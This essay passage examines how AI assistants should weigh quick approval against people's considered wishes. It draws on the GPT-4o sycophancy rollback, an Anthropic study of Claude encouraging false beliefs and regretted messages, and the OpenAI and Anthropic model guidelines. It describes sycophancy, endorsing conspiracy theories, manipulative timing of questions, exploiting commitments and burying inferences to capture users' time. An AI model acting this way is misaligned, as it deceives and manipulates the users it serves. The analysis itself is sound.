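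An assistant can combine the two approaches. It can use every kind of evidence to decide what to believe, suggest and ask, while letting the person's words limit what it does. For example, if the man tells his assistant to stop reminding him about his tablets, it can stop and still believe that he forgets them.

### Approval and later regret

A quick rating may deserve less weight than a considered request. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

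The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, and the ratings score it 1 point above. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score if the ratings have more than two thirds of the weight.

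Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users. It normally judges such trials by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they use the product. The results suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Looking at how people used the product as well as their ratings therefore didn't prevent the mistake. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

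OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures, so we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, gives more detail. The researchers used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, for example, Claude wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

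The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations from a separate set that users had rated.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

In roughly 50 cases in the main sample, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

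This doesn't show that the same people approved first and regretted it later, because the researchers compared different conversations and couldn't follow users from one to the next. The low ratings in the last row are partly due to the method, since the tool often identified such cases by the user's regret. We also don't know how users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may like to hand over decisions, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people can do so without acting against their values.

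Most users who came to believe false conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money. A developer who waited for complaints would miss these cases.

Anthropic's own reward model did not simply copy the users' ratings. The researchers had Claude draft 3,600 conversations that invited a model to take over a decision or confirm a dubious belief, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out such answers. They then generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. This barely changed the share of harmful answers, so the reward model didn't strongly favour them, but it didn't reliably weed them out either.

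When people rate advice highly but later regret following it, that is a reason to ask them again once they know how the advice turned out. The rating and the regret are both self-reports, so the difference between them doesn't justify preferring signals from the body or from clicks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to look beyond the literal request, OpenAI in its Model Spec (revised in October 2026) and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude (published in January 2026).

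| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Follow their letter and spirit, with priority depending on who gave them | Read them neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Deeper goals | Check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection | Consider the aim behind a request and the standards a person leaves unstated |
| Disagreement | Warn the user, then leave the decision to them | Voice concerns, then respect the user's choices about their own life |
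| Wellbeing | Strengthen people's ability to choose, and don't replace their relationships | Care about long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and encourage only reliance that people would endorse on reflection |

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both simple obedience and guesswork. It says a model that optimises for immediate approval fails where people most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency. Newsroom America reports a related rule that users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it.

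One of OpenAI's examples is close to the woman's case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a user who has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts placing the order straight away as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal as a violation because it takes that request too far. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would prefer to wait before deciding.

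Anthropic treats caring about a person's wellbeing as part of helping them, whereas OpenAI starts from what people intend and relies more on asking them. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches might differ most for a user who has never mentioned a long-term goal, such as a man who talks to a chatbot for six hours every night and seems content. Claude would have reason to care whether he has other company. OpenAI also wants its models to encourage contact with other people, but only as far as this fits the user's own goals.

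Both documents suggest that the woman's assistant should mention her earlier request and let her decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The cake case is fairly easy because asking takes almost no effort. It would be harder if the user had also told the model to stop asking. A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

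### Ask before acting on a signal

An assistant can use clicks, facial expressions and other signals to decide when to ask a question, then act on the person's answer. If the woman has ignored the nine o'clock reminder for a week, the assistant could ask whether she still wants it. It shouldn't silently replace her reading list with videos.

Too many questions would be annoying, so the assistant needs to judge whether a question is worth asking. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the question whose answer is likely to be most informative, and note that a developer can also account for the time it takes from the person. Suppose a wrong suggestion would reduce the woman's enjoyment by 1 unit, an interruption would reduce it by 0.1, and her answer would settle the matter. The assistant should then ask whenever its suggestion has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

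An AI could exploit this rule by choosing when and how to ask. A person is more likely to keep watching if asked "Shall I play the next one?" at eleven at night than if asked "How would you like to spend tonight?" at noon, and she may be sincere both times. The AI could also keep asking until she gives in, or ask only about habits that cost its owner money. A company could limit manipulation through timing by letting her choose when she is asked, or by picking the time at random. It could also record every question, including those she said no to, so that an auditor could see which answers the assistant accepted and which it asked about again.

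### Keep commitments that people can revoke

The woman's two statements about her phone conflict less if she sets the terms of the lock in advance. On Monday she could ask the assistant to lock the phone at eight every evening and, if she changes her mind, to wait ten minutes before unlocking it. When she asks for the phone on Friday, the assistant reminds her of Monday's request and asks whether she wants to make an exception. If she says yes, it unlocks the phone after ten minutes, or at once if her need is urgent. She can still cancel the whole arrangement over breakfast on Saturday.

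This approach gives her earlier decision some force, but lets her override it by accepting a small inconvenience that she chose herself. It doesn't assume that she was wiser on Monday than on Friday. If the assistant unlocked the phone instantly, her commitment would be useless, and if it refused until Monday, it would take away her right to change her mind.

An AI that aims to take up more of her time could also exploit this rule. It might invite her to commit when she is unusually enthusiastic, for example by suggesting a year's subscription to a reading course on New Year's Day, and then quote her words back to her when she tries to cancel. Or it could treat every passing request for a video as a change of mind. Cancelling a commitment should therefore take no more effort than making it, apart from any delay she has chosen. She should also be able to see all her commitments in one place,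 including any to use the assistant less.

### Show people what the AI has inferred

People can correct an inference only if they know about it. OpenAI tells its models to keep what a user has said apart from what the model has guessed, according to 日本時事新聞, and not to make unsupported claims about what it has stored or deleted. The woman's assistant might show her this:

| What she said | What the assistant inferred |
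|---|---|
| She wants to read in the evenings | She is more likely to read if her phone is in another room |
| She likes crime novels | She loses interest in most videos after a few minutes |

She could delete or correct anything in either column. Such a list would become more useful as assistants adapt to each user. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. To adapt to them, a model has to learn or guess more about each one.

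An assistant should tell a user what it infers about her, but not everyone it writes to for her. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives an example from the new Model Spec. A user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

Disclosure can also mislead. An AI could hide one important inference among 300 trivial ones. It could also tell the woman, "You're someone who needs to unwind with videos," and she might accept this as a discovery about herself. People sometimes defend choices they never made, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the inference was right. A neutral wording, such as "You watched videos on 26 of the last 30 evenings. Is that what you want?", lets her interpret the pattern herself.

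The list may also be incomplete, because a neural network can act on a pattern that nobody has put into words. An auditor could test for this by deleting an inference from a copy of the woman's profile and comparing the assistant's suggestions for the copy and the original. If the suggestions stay the same, either the inference didn't affect them or the system still holds it in another form.

A company could check whether these rules leave people better off by asking a random sample of users a month later whether they stand by what the assistant helped them do. But if the company trained the assistant to improve those answers, the assistant might learn to make people feel good about bad decisions, as some of Claude's users felt good about their false beliefs. It would be safer to keep some of the answers out of training and let outside researchers compare them with what happened to the users.
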